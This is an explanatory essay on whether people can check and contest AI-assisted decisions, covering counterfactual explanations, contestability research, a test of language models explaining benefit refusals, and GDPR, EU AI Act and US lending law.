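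The value of such a design depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that making a doctor answer first raises the share of wrong advice she overrides from 20% to 50%, but lowers the share of right advice she follows from 95% to 90%. If there are two possible diagnoses and the AI is right in 75 cases out of 100, answering first raises her number of correct decisions from about 76 to 80. If the AI is right in 95 cases, it lowers the number from about 91 to 88. As models improve, a hospital may do better to require a first answer only when the AI is unsure, or when accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

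A gentler approach is to encourage people to question the advice. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. The result is promising because it comes from actual lending, where officers have other work and their decisions affect borrowers.

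Neither approach is likely to work if people lack the time to check the advice or have nothing to check it against. All the radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed made their own judgement first, yet two of the three departments rarely used the AI's results. A hospital that wants its doctors to question an AI has to schedule extra time for this and give them the older scans, test results or similar cases that could show whether the doctor or the AI is right.

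## Whether the person affected can challenge a decision with an explanation

A loan officer who doubts an explanation can look for more evidence, but the applicant usually has only the bank's letter. The applicant can change something and apply again, which is called recourse, or contest the refusal as wrong.

An applicant needs different facts to seek recourse than to complain about discrimination. As Huang and Grote point out, recourse depends on things she can change, such as her savings, while a complaint about discrimination often depends on things she can't, such as her race or age. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

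### When a refusal is wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and lends when the chance of repayment is above a threshold $\tau$. Let $y=1$ if the applicant would repay, let $x$ be her true details, and let $\tilde x$ be the details in the bank's file. Let $p$ be the true share of people with given details who would repay, and let $\hat p$ be the model's estimate of $p$.

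| Decision | The bank lends if |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | $y=1$ |
| Epistemically correct | $p(x)>\tau$ |
| Actual | $\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$ |

A bank's refusal of a loan is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically contestable if her true details put her chance of repaying above the bank's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and 70% of people with her details would repay. The refusal is then epistemically correct, even though she would probably have repaid. She could still object that 80% is too strict, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical disputes aside.

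Many researchers expect that an explanation will reveal a wrong refusal when it conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records, and it refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. The tree would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382, which seems absurd because a larger loan is normally harder to repay.

If the two requests deserve the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but the wrong one could be the approval at 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the applicant's common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her. They prove similar limits for LIME and anchors.

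The tree classified 68% of applicants correctly, but 70% were good risks, so a bank that approved everyone would have been right more often. That is a stronger argument against the model than the odd counterfactual, but it doesn't show that this refusal was wrong either.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The most straightforward is an error in the applicant's file, if the model would approve her after the bank corrected it.

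Another ground for challenging a decision is evidence the model didn't use. If a detection program flags a student's essay for cheating, she could show her professor earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a proof that, on average, decisions based on more facts are wrong no more often than decisions based on fewer. But the proof gives all errors equal weight, which is appropriate only if the decision threshold is 50%.

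An applicant who brings favourable evidence about herself may well be right to expect a reversal, but a bank that collects more evidence about everyone may turn away more people who would have repaid. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 200 applicants each appear to have an 85% chance. The bank would lend to them all and be wrong about the 30 who default. If new evidence shows that half have a 95% chance and half have a 75% chance, the bank will refuse the 100 with the lower chance, 75 of whom would have repaid. With five defaults among the other 100, it is now wrong about 80 people. The bank still benefits because it avoids 25 bad loans, and its threshold implies that a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one.

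The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. If a share $q$ of these models would approve the applicant, the chance that a randomly chosen one is wrong about her is at least

$$\min(q,\,1-q)$$

For example, if 8 of 20 models would approve an applicant, at least 8 (40%) are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants about such disagreement. But the 40% is the chance of an error before the bank picks its model. Once a model has refused her, the figure doesn't show whether she should have been refused, and most of the models agree with the refusal. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision.

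### A refused mortgage

Huang and Grote imagine a woman called Aisha whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. Suppose she earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,400 towards debts, or 28% of her income. The bank's file also lists an $800 monthly payment on a car loan she has already paid off, which raises the figure to 44%.

The bank could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if the figure had been below 40%. She can work out that it already is, and ask for a review. But the bank could also truthfully say that it would have approved her with a deposit $15,000 larger. That wouldn't reveal the mistake, and she might spend two years saving. A program that searches for the smallest change can't identify which answer would expose an error in her file. Huang and Grote's simpler remedy is for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

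According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Aisha should prove she has paid off the car loan, and the bank should run the model again with 28%. If the model approves her, the bank has to reverse its decision or admit it doesn't trust its model. If the model still rejects her, she can ask how many equally good models would approve her, or bring new evidence, such as a contract for a better-paid job.

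The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Huang and Grote require only enough information to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning the decision. The counterfactual about the 40% limit meets the first standard but not the second. Both papers also propose letting applicants run the model on inputs they choose, which would still produce counterfactual explanations.

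Choosing which counterfactual questions to ask matters most in cases of discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a lawsuit over employers' use of personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview if his test result had been better. He would still have to show that his illness had lowered the result but didn't affect his ability to do the job. A counterfactual showing that a rejected applicant would have got an interview if he had been white might be enough evidence of discrimination by itself.

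Some discrimination shows up only when several characteristics are changed together. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With $n$ yes-or-no characteristics there are $2^n-1$ combinations to check, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Applicants can't run unlimited queries, because the answers could let outsiders copy the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal and technical knowledge help people choose what to ask. They don't say how much cost would be reasonable.

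### When the bank chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company and doctors working together to improve its skin cancer system all want the most useful explanation. In an adversarial setting, a bank that expects a complaint has a reason to give the applicant an explanation she can't use against it.

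The bank can choose among many defensible explanations, so it doesn't have to lie. For a common type of black-box model trained on German credit records, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. The bank can also choose among attribution methods, which often explain the same output differently, and among models. Two models made the same prediction for 94% of cases in a diabetes dataset, but their SHAP charts could differ even in those cases.

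The choice of comparison data can matter just as much. If the bank uses SHAP and compares a woman only with other women, the explanation will attribute none of the refusal to her sex, however heavily the model penalises women.

A regulator could limit this freedom by prescribing a method and a comparison group, but the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator, who can run thousands of invented applications that differ only in sex, but it is less useful to an applicant who has no access to the model and may have only the bank's explanation to go on.

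### Reasons for the rule itself

Even if the model and the file are correct, an applicant may still object to the rule. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people also need justifications, meaning the goals and values behind a system. Justifications give reasons why it is acceptable to decide this way, unlike responsibility explanations, which identify who is accountable.

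Kolářová and Schmude take as their example a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability. One sample information sheet gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong rating could harm someone. Another lists the ethical principles behind the system. They want such sheets to invite disagreement, so that readers can decide whether to contest the decision and whom to contact.

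Aisha's bank might say that it set the 40% limit because borrowers above it often fall behind on their payments. A borrower with large savings could reply that the limit makes no sense in her case. She would be challenging the rule itself, whereas Aisha's complaint is that the bank applied the rule to the wrong figures.

Kolářová and Schmude also expect justifications to make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. They cite a project in which people who helped set the priorities of an algorithm for distributing donated food became more willing to accept decisions that favoured others. A bank's applicants usually have no such say in its rules. A good reason for the 40% limit might also persuade Aisha to drop a valid complaint about her file.

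Explanations can also protect the decision-maker from challenge. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* argues this from a case study of the COMPAS risk score. A judge who follows a high score can defend herself by pointing to science, but one who departs from it has to justify the decision personally. A post-hoc explanation such as "prior arrests" gives the judge a convenient reason to follow the score, but the defendant still doesn't learn why those arrests should outweigh everything in his favour.

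The argument is plausible, but the case study doesn't measure how often judges think this way. The parole board eventually released Glenn Rodríguez despite his high score. The author recommends combining interpretable models with an effective right to contest decisions, and accepts that the models alone would not be enough. A judge could cite "prior arrests" from a readable points score just as easily.

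### Advice that leads to another refusal

People who choose recourse need advice that works. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether 20 language models could provide it when explaining refusals under fixed rules, including US rules on public housing, food assistance and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above $100,000 and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A model's explanation was correct that the assets were too high, but if the family reduced them and applied again, the new application would still be refused because of the home.

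Let $R_1,\dots,R_k$ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and let $C$ be the facts cited in the explanation that the applicant can change. Changing those facts can lead to approval only if

$$C\cap R_j\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } j$$

The explanation has to include at least one changeable fact from every set. The family's explanation included nothing from the set containing the home.

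The leading commercial models met this condition in 92% to 99% of cases chosen to have several reasons for refusal, and the smallest open models did so in 23% to 70%. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more separate reasons. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

When an explanation meets the condition, some change to the cited facts would lead to approval, but the explanation may not say which. Arunkumar V therefore also applied the exact changes that 13 of the models proposed when writing to the applicant. These changes led to approval in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. A language model extracted the proposed changes from the text, and nobody checked its extractions by hand.

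Reviewers can easily miss this problem. Three language models used as judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two ratings when asked whether the reasons were correct. The best judge separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work.

The models could read the rules, which they could not do with a black box. Without the rules, one model's success rate fell from 97% to 58%. People who contest a decision can face the same difficulty. If Aisha's file contained two errors and each was enough for a refusal, correcting only the car loan error would change nothing, and the bank might conclude that this error hadn't mattered.

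### What the law requires

The FDA's rule on clinical software concerns what doctors can review, but other laws give rights to the person affected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court's press release states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court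 says* (2025) reports that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The court also accepted that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be clear enough, but that simply handing over the algorithm would not be. A tested counterfactual, together with a list of the data used, might therefore satisfy the ruling. An attribution chart is riskier because a missing bar, like the one for debt in the earlier Shapley example, could mislead the person about which data the model used. An explanation from a program that only imitates the model may describe a procedure the bank never applied.

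Douglas (2025) argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to support a challenge. That claim is too broad because it includes counterfactuals that someone has tested on the model. But satisfying the ruling doesn't guarantee that a person can contest the decision, since a true counterfactual about Aisha's deposit would not reveal the error. Her separate GDPR rights to see her data and have mistakes corrected would help her more.

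Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. People may already be able to use Article 86, though, because the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes. A faithful post-hoc explanation could identify some of the main elements, but it would not satisfy the article alone, because the bank would also have to say what its staff did with the model's output.

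In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, so a plausible explanation that cites the wrong factors would break the rule. But the official commentary says that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender with five grounds for refusal might therefore list only four, and an applicant who fixed those four could still be refused.

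The commentary allows lenders that use points scores to find the main reasons in more than one way. They can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose a refused applicant has these points:

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 24 |
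| Payment history | 15 | 22 | 25 |

The rejected applicant falls furthest short on income (by 12 points) when compared with all applicants, but on payment history (by 10 points) when compared with those who just passed. The lender could give either as the main reason. For a points-based score, SHAP gives the same shortfalls as the first comparison if it also compares her with all applicants, so a post-hoc explanation can satisfy the rule. A black box has no separate points for each factor, so it is much harder to show that the stated reasons are accurate.

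Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may be more useful to Aisha. If a lender relies on a credit report to refuse her, it must name the agency that supplied it. She can then get a free copy of the report, find the car loan and dispute it.
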